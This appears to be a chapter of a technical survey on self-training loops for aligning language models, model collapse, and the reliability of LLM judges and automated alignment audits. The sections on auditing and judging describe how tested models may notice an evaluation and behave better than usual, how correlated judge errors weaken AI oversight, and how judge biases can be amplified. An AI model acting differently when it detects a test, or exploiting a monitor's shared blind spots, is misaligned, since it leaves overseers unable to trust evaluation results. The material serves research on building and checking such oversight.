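In most of the experiments so far, one or more teachers generated data and a student trained on them once. A model can also be its own teacher by generating data, training on them, and repeating the process with the slightly improved model. The gains usually level off after a few rounds. If they continued indefinitely, a developer would need neither a closed model nor human labels after the first round. Most published methods also rely on more outside help than their names suggest.

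### The loop, and why it needs a judge

In each round, the current model or another one writes new prompts. The current model samples several answers to each prompt, and a judge scores them. The developer then trains the model on the best answers with SFT, or on pairs of good and bad answers with DPO, and starts the next round with the newly trained model.

Without the judging step, the model would have nothing to learn. Suppose a developer runs SFT on every answer $y$ that the model $\pi_\theta$ samples for a prompt $x$. At the start of training, the average gradient is

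$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to one. The model already gives its own answers the right probabilities, so only the luck of the draw in a finite sample can change it.

Any real improvement therefore needs information that the samples don't contain. Selection adds some, because the judge's scores distinguish answers that the model was about equally likely to write. A tool, such as a program that checks code or mathematics, can add more. The developer can also bring in outside data, such as human examples, web text or another model's answers.

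### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version of the loop that later methods build on, in which the model being trained is also the judge. The team first fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote these gradings, and the team kept the ones that ranked the answers the same way people had.

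In each round after that, the model answered every new prompt four times and graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a DPO pair. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. (The paper counts the initial SFT as the first of three iterations.)

As the answers improved, the judge's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% after SFT to 81.7% after the second DPO round, without new grading examples. The reward model is usually frozen, which limits what the student can learn from it. A judge that keeps improving might raise that limit.

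The gain in answer quality is harder to interpret because the average answer more than doubled in length and the AlpacaEval 2 scores did not correct for length. Accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly during the DPO rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7%. The training process also used two other models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already aligned, generated the new prompts, and Anthropic's closed model Claude 2 compared checkpoints to determine when to stop training.

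### ALMA: ten rounds from a base model

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) tried to align a model without using one that was already aligned. They started with the Llama 3 8B base model, 5,000 example answers from Daring-Anteater, a public SFT dataset, and 4,000 judge labels, in which annotators scored answers from 0 to 10.

The base model wrote 100 million different prompts with a version of Self-Instruct. Common requests dominated, so the team sorted the prompts into a million clusters and drew each round's 50,000 prompts from different clusters. The model then wrote 200 answers to each prompt, and the judge picked one for SFT. Over ten rounds, the model wrote 100 million answers, of which 500,000 became training data.

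Picking the best of 200 answers requires a judge that can separate good answers from very good ones, and whole-number scores produce too many ties. ALMA's judge therefore takes an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.3, 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.1, the answer scores 8.8. This change alone raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%. Training the judge on 20,000 of its own judgements raised it further to 86.3%.

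ALMA's final model scored 8.22 out of 10 on five chat benchmarks graded by GPT-4o, almost the same as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 8.25. It was trained on answers it wrote itself, whereas the students trained on Magpie data had imitated Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. The self-training loop contributed fairly little to the score. The first SFT stage, on only 5,000 examples, raised the base model from 4.00 to 7.94, and ten rounds of self-training added the last 0.28 points.

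Generation and training for those rounds took 512 GPUs about five days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours, compared with 614 to generate Magpie-Pro. ALMA also used ArmoRM, an outside reward model, to choose the method's settings, so its inputs were not quite limited to the 9,000 labelled examples.

### SynPO: three keywords and a closed model's answers

In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe SynPO, a method that writes each prompt from three keywords. To train the prompt writer, they took two keywords from an existing prompt and one from an unrelated prompt. For the career question, these might be "enthusiasm", "career" and "volcano", and the model learns to ignore "volcano" and write a sensible request. The trained model then writes 50,000 prompts per round, using keywords from random paragraphs of web text to keep the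 subjects varied.

SynPO also gets its preference pairs from an unusual source. In each round, it trains a second copy of the model, the improver, to turn the current model's answers into better ones. The improved answer becomes the chosen response and the original model's answer the rejected one. A small reward model discards pairs in which the two are about equally good.

SynPO calls its method self-boosting, but the improver learns what counts as a better answer from 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers. The starting models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had already gone through SFT on UltraChat but were not fully aligned.

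The paper's comparisons suggest that SynPO's gains depend heavily on answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model. Four rounds of SynPO raised Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score from 5.4 to 32.1. When Llama instead sampled five answers per prompt and the same reward model picked the best and worst, four rounds raised the score only to 14.2. Training directly on the GPT-4 Turbo answers, without the loop, gave 20.1 with SFT and 24.6 with preference training added, so the loop made better use of those answers than direct training did. On Arena-Hard, both models peaked in the third round and slipped in the fourth.

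### Self-Alignment Optimization: one model for everything

In Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), a single model generates the prompts, the answers and the preferences. Yin, Wei and colleagues (*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, 2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it up to 60,000 personas from PersonaHub. The model wrote one request for each persona and two answers to each request, then chose the better answer. They trained it on the resulting pairs with SimPO. One round raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 69.2 and its Arena-Hard score from 40.8 to 54.3. Its average on six tests with fixed answers barely changed.

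Gemma's own labels also seemed to work better for training it than GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o's labels on 10,000 of the same prompts, the trained model won 53% of comparisons, against 74% with its own labels. But after correction for length, the difference shrank from 21 points to 7, and labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini did slightly better than Gemma's own. Random labels lowered the win rate to 9%, compared with 39% for the untrained model, so label quality mattered.

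The table lists the four methods, but its rows are not comparable. The self-rewarding scores are not corrected for length, and Qwen2-72B, rather than a GPT model, graded the two-round SAO run.

| Method | Starting model | Material from outside the loop | Rounds after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 before | AlpacaEval 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B, base | 3,200 human answers, human rankings, an aligned model's prompts | 2 | 9.9 (after SFT) | 20.4 |
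| ALMA | Llama 3 8B, base | 5,000 example answers, 4,000 human scores | 10 | 1.1 (before SFT) | 22.8 |
| SynPO | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers, web keywords, a reward model | 4 | 5.4 | 32.1 |
| SAO | Gemma 2 9B, already aligned | persona descriptions | 2 | 56.5 | 74.1 |

What each result can show depends on the starting model. ALMA is evidence that a base model needs only a few thousand labels to become a good chatbot. SAO needs no labels, but it starts from Gemma, which Google had already trained to follow instructions and compare answers. SAO doesn't replace the data used for that training, so it shows that an aligned model can get more out of its existing post-training. *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2025) shows the same with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which graded its own answers by how well they expressed an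 abstract value made up of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model on this value in 87% of decided comparisons. The prompts came from the closed model o4-mini.

### The gap between judging and answering

A model can improve on its own judgements only where it is better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers of a model $f$, and $f_g$ stands for the same answers after a judge $g$ has filtered them, the generation-verification gap is

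$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f).$$

In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the new model only reproduces the filtered answers, one round can add at most the gap.

Suppose a model answers 60% of maths questions correctly, makes mistakes it can detect on 20%, and makes mistakes it can't detect on the other 20%. Filtering out the detectable mistakes leaves 60 correct answers out of every 80, or 75%, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is 15 points. If training then reproduces the filtered answers perfectly, the new model is right 75% of the time. But it can't detect any of its remaining mistakes, so a second round of filtering removes nothing and the gap is zero.

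Real models behave much like this. Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen 1.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The models also lost variety. Later versions were more likely to get at least one answer right when given a few attempts per question, but less likely when given many. The loop had removed correct answers that the model rarely gave and failed to recognise. For the two smallest models, some of the first round's improvement came only from learning to put the answer in the required format.

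The size of the gap depends on the task. On factual questions it stayed below one percentage point for every Qwen 2 model tested, because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering could raise Qwen 2 72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller versions gained nothing, even though checking a sudoku is easier than solving one. The gap, as a share of the possible improvement, also grew with pretraining compute. Current models should therefore gain more from each round than these older ones did, but they may not improve for more rounds, since the larger models in the study stopped improving as quickly as the small ones.

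ALMA improved over ten rounds, which looks like an exception, but the total gain was small, its judge had learned from human scores, and every round used new prompts. Gemma also improved on its own drafts in the mixture-of-agents experiment, but that experiment ran for only one round.

More recent evidence supports the idea that models are poor judges of answers to questions they answer badly themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge compared answers that a smaller model had revised with and without a user's feedback. The judge preferred the version with feedback 87.7% of the time when it could repair the original answer itself, and 72.2% of the time when it could not. The lower figure is still well above chance, so the judge's preferences remain somewhat useful on the harder cases.

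SAO fits the pattern too. When Gemma judged answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Gemma student scored 67.3 on AlpacaEval 2, nearly as high as with Gemma's own answers. When Llama judged Gemma's answers, the student scored 58.4, barely above its 56.5 before this training. Llama-3.2-3B got slightly worse when it was its own judge, though the change could be due to chance. The smaller Gemma-2-2B improved by eight points, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model can train itself.

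### When the judge's mistakes grow

A vanishing gap would only stop the improvement, but the judge's mistakes can do harm, because training rewards the wrong answers the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%.

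If the model is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts wrong answers at a rate $p$ and rejects right ones at a rate $q$, the judge overstates accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,p-a\,q\;\le\;1-a.$$

The overstatement can therefore never exceed the model's error rate. Here the limit was 80 percentage points, and the overstatement reached 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without written reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the overstatement was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that the model mostly gets wrong, which are also the ones where a developer would most like it to improve.

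Adding judges had limited benefit. After the first round of training, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all of them had to agree before accepting one. Making the judge solve the problem before it used the answer worked much better. A judge that saw the answer and was told to recompute it accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own solution first, it accepted 1.2%, because it could then approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This method requires questions with a definite answer, which most chat requests don't have. For example, two good lists of career ideas can have nothing in common.

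### Do unwanted traits build up?

Since students pick up habits such as sycophancy from their teachers, a model trained on its own output might reinforce its own habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and then trained them on their own output for several cycles. With SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded, as the zero average gradient would predict. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. For example, superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 initial examples but faded in one with 26. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs, and the text usually became less coherent.

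DPO gave a different result. Each chosen response came from the latest model and each rejected one from the original, a setup that imitates users who always prefer the newest version. When each cycle continued from the previous model, optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew steadily, in some runs to an extreme. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly eliminated this growth.

Restarting is therefore an easy precaution, and ALMA and SynPO both do it, while Yuan and colleagues trained each version from the last. The DPO experiments did not cover sycophancy, the trait that DPO had amplified in Olmo 3. They also used no judge, so they do not show whether a judge that favours flattery would bring the growth back. Neither ALMA nor the original self-rewarding study evaluated safety, so the effects of these loops on behaviour remain largely untested.

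### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. Sampling error alone can cause it, even without a bad judge and even when the model is as simple as a normal distribution.

Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The estimated variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

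$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\Big(1-\frac{1}{100}\Big)\sigma^2.$$

Each later round draws 100 numbers from the latest fitted distribution, discards the old ones, and fits again. The expected variance falls by 1% per round, so after 100 rounds it is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ of the original. The median is lower, at about 13% of the original, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

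Rare values disappear first. At the start, about one number in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, about one in 1,000 is that far from the mean. For a language model, the rare values would be unusual requests, minority dialects or uncommon but correct solutions.

The outcome changes completely if the old numbers stay in the dataset. Suppose each round adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, including the original 100, and refits on the whole collection. The fit in round $k$ then shrinks the expected variance by a factor of only $1-1/(100k^2)$, and even after infinitely many rounds the expected variance is

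$$\sigma^2\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{1}{100k^2}\Big)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/10)}{\pi/10}\approx 0.98\,\sigma^2.$$

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results for generative models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that repeated training on generated data distorts what a model has learned and erases unlikely outputs. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the error stays bounded if generated data accumulate alongside the original real data.

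According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of the subject, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that even 0.1% of synthetic data can keep a model from improving further. This is compatible with the finding that accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, because a bounded error can still level off at a higher level than it would with real data.

### How far collapse applies to alignment data

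The classic collapse results are for unfiltered data, but alignment loops filter their data heavily. These loops also usually run for only a few rounds, and ALMA restarts each round from a base model trained on large amounts of human-written text. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to cause collapse in such loops.

Filtering also reduces variety. If the numbers in the normal example are quality scores and a perfect judge keeps the better half, the average rises by 0.8 standard deviations, but the variance falls to 36% of its previous value. One round of selection narrows the distribution as much as a hundred rounds of unfiltered copying. A narrower spread of quality is desirable, but filtering does harm when it removes rare but good answers along with the bad ones, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

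Most evidence on filtered data is favourable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites studies in which checked synthetic data trained much better models than unchecked data and, in some settings, better models than the full human-written dataset did. *SynthSentry* (2026) mentions a proof that repeated retraining on curated output optimises for human preferences if the curation is reliable, but it also lists work in which gains from self-improvement reversed during post-training.

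Averages may also hide a milder form of collapse. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic maths data and estimated how well it had mastered individual skills before and after. It got better at problems about money and data, where it was already good, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. They attribute this to models tending to write the kinds of problems they can already solve.

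The proposed remedy, KITE, uses the model's failures to identify which skills it lacks, then has it write new problems for those skills. It keeps problems on which the model's likely answers disagree moderately, on the assumption that the model has little to learn when they all agree and that the problem is too hard when they disagree widely. Training on this data raised Qwen-3-4B-Instruct's average over four reasoning benchmarks from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for human data and 71.5 for Self-Instruct. The gains are small, and because a stronger outside model checked all the answers, the loop again had a source of new information.

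*SynthSentry* points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has labels to check the data against. Someone who downloads a public dataset may meet none of these conditions, and may continue a loop that other people started, without knowing how many rounds it has been through.

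## Evaluating the result without a closed judge

Closed models produced most of the chat scores reported so far. Wang and colleagues tested their mixture of agents on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use GPT models as graders. GPT-4o graded the safety answers in *More is Less*. A developer could keep closed models out of training and still need one to find out whether the training worked. Open-weight judges can remove that dependence, but they share many of the closed judges' faults.

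### What a win rate measures

In AlpacaEval, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024), the tested model and GPT-4 Turbo each answer 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A win rate of 44% therefore means that the judge slightly favors GPT-4 Turbo's answers over the student's. The win rate doesn't measure how many answers were correct or which ones people would have chosen.

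GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers in Arena-Hard, and it also helped to choose the questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and the team sampled 500 prompts from the topics that scored well. To judge a model, GPT-4 Turbo writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, with the order of the two answers swapped.

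The main argument for trusting these benchmarks is that they rank models much as people do. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.98 for length-corrected AlpacaEval and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. But those rankings included models as far apart in ability as Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. Research on alignment data usually compares two versions of the same small model, which are much harder to tell apart.

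Li, Chiang and colleagues therefore also counted how many pairs of models a benchmark could separate, with no overlap between their 95% confidence intervals. Arena-Hard separated 87% of pairs and MT-Bench only 23%. MT-Bench was the only benchmark where GPT-4o did better than the open-weight mixture, both as a teacher and as a judge, so that advantage may be mostly noise.

A judge that often disagrees with people about single answers can still rank models well if its mistakes are random rather than systematic, because random mistakes average out over hundreds of questions.

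### Length and formatting

Length is the easiest systematic mistake to demonstrate. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(a+b\tanh(\ell)+c\,\gamma_x\big).$$

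Here $a$ is the tested model's strength relative to the baseline, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers in standard deviations, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $b$ and $c$ are fitted coefficients. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\ell$ set to zero. Suppose $b$ is 0.7 and the two models are equally good, so that $a$ and $c$ are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other then wins with probability $\sigma(0.7\times0.76)$, or 63%, and the correction brings this back to 50%.

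With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models that had undergone preference training. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the models' developers having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

Some of the effect of length remains after correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey length limits, then moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Several comparisons between datasets rest on differences smaller than these six points, as do comparisons between most of the judges that labelled preference pairs for Wang and colleagues.

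Formatting has a similar effect. Asking Llama-3.1-70B for more detailed answers raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li, Chiang and colleagues added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression, the detailed version scored slightly below the ordinary one (39.8 against 41.7). Developers who use preference training have an especially good reason to apply this correction, because DPO can greatly exaggerate such habits, as it did with bold headings. However, the correction only covers features included in the regression.

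### Judges that favour their own students

A judge's preference for its own style is harder to describe as a list of features. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work in which judges recognised and preferred their own text, and later work that linked this preference to the text's familiarity, regardless of who wrote it. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should also favour student models trained on its output.

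Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the resulting students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. If $w_{AB}$ is the win rate that judge $B$ gives to the student of teacher $A$, the preference leakage score is

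$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{AA}-w_{AB}}{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}+\frac{w_{BB}-w_{BA}}{w_{BB}+w_{BA}}\right).$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, the score is 20%. A score of zero means the judges agree about the two students.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6%, and the Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4%. The scores were slightly higher with a 14B Qwen student. An open-weight judge therefore has the same fault as a closed one.

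GPT-4o and Llama, however, scored −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. Because the score only detects disagreement between judges, a result near zero could mean either that neither judge favours its own student or that both favour the same style, and so favour both students. The second explanation seems quite possible, since both judges disagreed sharply with Gemini. If it is right, replacing a GPT judge with a Llama judge would leave much of the bias in place.

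The team then varied how closely the judges were related to the teachers, using the Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher is a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The judge is another model from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
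| The judge is from an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The row with the Mistral teacher matters most for open-weight data. If an open-weight teacher learned from GPT answers, a GPT judge could overrate that teacher's student almost as much as it overrates a student trained directly by GPT. The low score for older judges may partly reflect their weakness, because noisier verdicts reduce any measured preference.

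Leakage probably helped GPT-4o's student when GPT-4o and the mixture of agents were compared as teachers under a GPT judge, so the mixture's win is more convincing than it looks, unless the open-weight teachers were also trained on GPT output. PiKa's lead over Magpie is less convincing because GPT-4o was both PiKa's teacher and the judge.

Leakage was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO. Using a closed model as the preference judge therefore distorts later grading less than using closed-model answers for SFT. When the team mixed the teachers' answers with other data, leakage rose with the share of teacher answers, and no share was small enough to be safe.

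The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers when asked to. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers do differ recognisably by student. Rewriting the answers in a neutral style lowered the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on subjective tasks such as writing.

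Evidence from public leaderboards is thin. The three Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than in human votes. This is in the expected direction, but three models are too few to establish much.

### Errors that judges share

A judge can also favour models that are not related to it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers to multiple-choice questions are:

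$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would pick the same option about 65% of the time. If two models with that accuracy pick the same option 83% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.51, which means they tend to make the same mistakes.

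Nine open-weight judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Models more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models are also more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B did better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

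The likely reason is that a judge can't detect a mistake it would make itself. The experiment is correlational, though, and covers questions with definite answers.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104,$$

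or 10.4%. If the judges are always wrong on the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Real judges fall in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine open-weight and closed models classify whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the most common label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of independent votes of

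$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. However many similar judges join the panel, the number can't exceed $1/0.391$, about 2.6. In the three-judge example, if the judges shared a single verdict 39% of the time and were independent otherwise, the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time.

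Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On RewardBench, the effective number of independent judges was 2.0. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges were not independent.

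Earlier studies found that panels of small models from different families did better than single large judges. Kohli points out that a panel easily beats its average member but not necessarily its best one. A panel therefore mostly protects against picking a bad judge.

Adding newer models may not help. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

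### How well open-weight judges agree with people

In 2024, closed judges did better than open ones on hard questions, though not always by much. Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation with human votes of 0.93 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus, and 0.71 with the open model Llama-3-70B. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites Prometheus, a specialised open judge reported to be comparable to GPT-4 when it receives a scoring guide and a reference answer.

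The gap has since closed on at least some tasks. On Kohli's main dataset, two open-weight judges, Qwen3-32B (28.2%) and Llama 4 Maverick (29.9%), had the lowest error rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 31.7% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 32.4% and GPT-4o on 35.4%. Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the errors are reasonable minority readings. Claude was the best judge on one of the other two datasets. The task was also classifying sentence pairs, which differs from judging advice.

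Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. PairRM had a low average on RewardBench and did no better than guessing on safety and reasoning, but Wang and colleagues list its score for ordinary chat as 90.2. That high score makes it less surprising that PairRM's labels improved a student's chat scores. The large models in the mixture all did well on ordinary chat, but on deliberately difficult chat pairs Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1, Llama-3.1-70B 70.2 and GPT-4o 70.4.

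Small models are still unreliable judges of safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to score about 280,000 responses, mostly from safety benchmarks. All three judges gave the same label to only 22% of the responses, and any two agreed on 36% to 53%, so a label chosen by majority vote is not very trustworthy.

Training a judge on human choices seems to help more than adding judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, a single Qwen3-8B judge trained on human preferences predicted them better than the majority vote of eight untrained judges.

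Open weights let evaluators change a judge's internals, which a closed service doesn't allow. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports locating the internal directions that carry a judge's position and length bias and switching them off. It also warns that someone could use the same directions to strengthen the bias.

### Tests that models write

Models can write the tests as well as judge the answers. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues), which first appeared in 2022, as an early example. In the simplest form, a model writes many questions about a trait, each with the answer that would reveal it. Such a list takes little compute to run, but it doesn't allow follow-up questions when a reply is evasive.

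Automated auditing can follow up on a model's answers. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, needs only a short instruction called a seed, such as "find out whether the model gives up a correct answer under pressure". An auditor model invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates any tools the tested model calls, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on dozens of dimensions. In the pilot, Anthropic used 111 seeds on 14 models and passed the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

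The scores depend on the scoring guide. For jailbreaks, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives a 1 for a clear refusal, 2 to 4 for a refusal that includes some hedged help, 5 to 7 for meaningful partial help and 8 to 10 for concrete instructions. The judge scores the worst moment of the conversation, even if it comes after twenty good replies.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and tried to make the scenarios more realistic, because models that notice a test may behave better than usual. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and flags any that look implausible for rewriting. Together with more detailed seeds, this led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising the test. Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare models, since their absolute level depends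 on the choice of seeds. IT Brief Australia reports that Anthropic has also linked Petri to Bloom, another open-source tool, which examines single behaviours in more depth.

Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. The code is open, but the auditor and judge models are usually closed. For Petri 2.0, the auditors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and the judges were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. *Automated Researchers* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 for both.

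Running many audits can make results look more precise than they are. *Alignment Forecasting* compared ways of filtering training data, using 1,500 audits for each, and the average scores all fell between 2.8 and 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Those audits covered only 15 kinds of failure, and scores for the same kind tend to be correlated, so the effective sample size was much smaller than 1,500.

### Audits run on open-weight models

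Gautam and colleagues tested whether open-weight models can do this work. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations such as a Norwegian public agency that has no safety benchmark in its own language and can't send transcripts to a foreign company. In each fixed scenario, the auditor talks to the tested model, and the judge rates the outcome from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The overall score is the average rating rescaled to 0–100.

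The auditors and judges were versions of Qwen3.5 with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters. To test whether the scores were meaningful, the team compared ordinary Qwen3.5 models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. With the two larger models as auditor and judge, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the altered copy in at least 89% of cases. A single run's score could differ from the ten-run average by eight points, so runs need to be repeated.

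GPT-5's ratings served as the reference for the other judges. Of the cases GPT-5 rated severe, the 4B judge rated 44% as minor or harmless. The 35B and 122B judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged the cases a second time. By this measure, the 35B open-weight judge is close to a leading closed one at recognising serious failures.

The choice of auditor mattered more for comparisons. A weak auditor doesn't put enough pressure on the tested model. GPT-5 applied so much pressure that all the safe models scored badly and the differences between them almost disappeared. An auditor that strong is useful for finding failures but not for deciding which of two students is safer. Anthropic's experiments with *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, also suggest that the questioning matters. Tools in which a helper model wrote varied prompts were the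 most effective at uncovering the behaviours.

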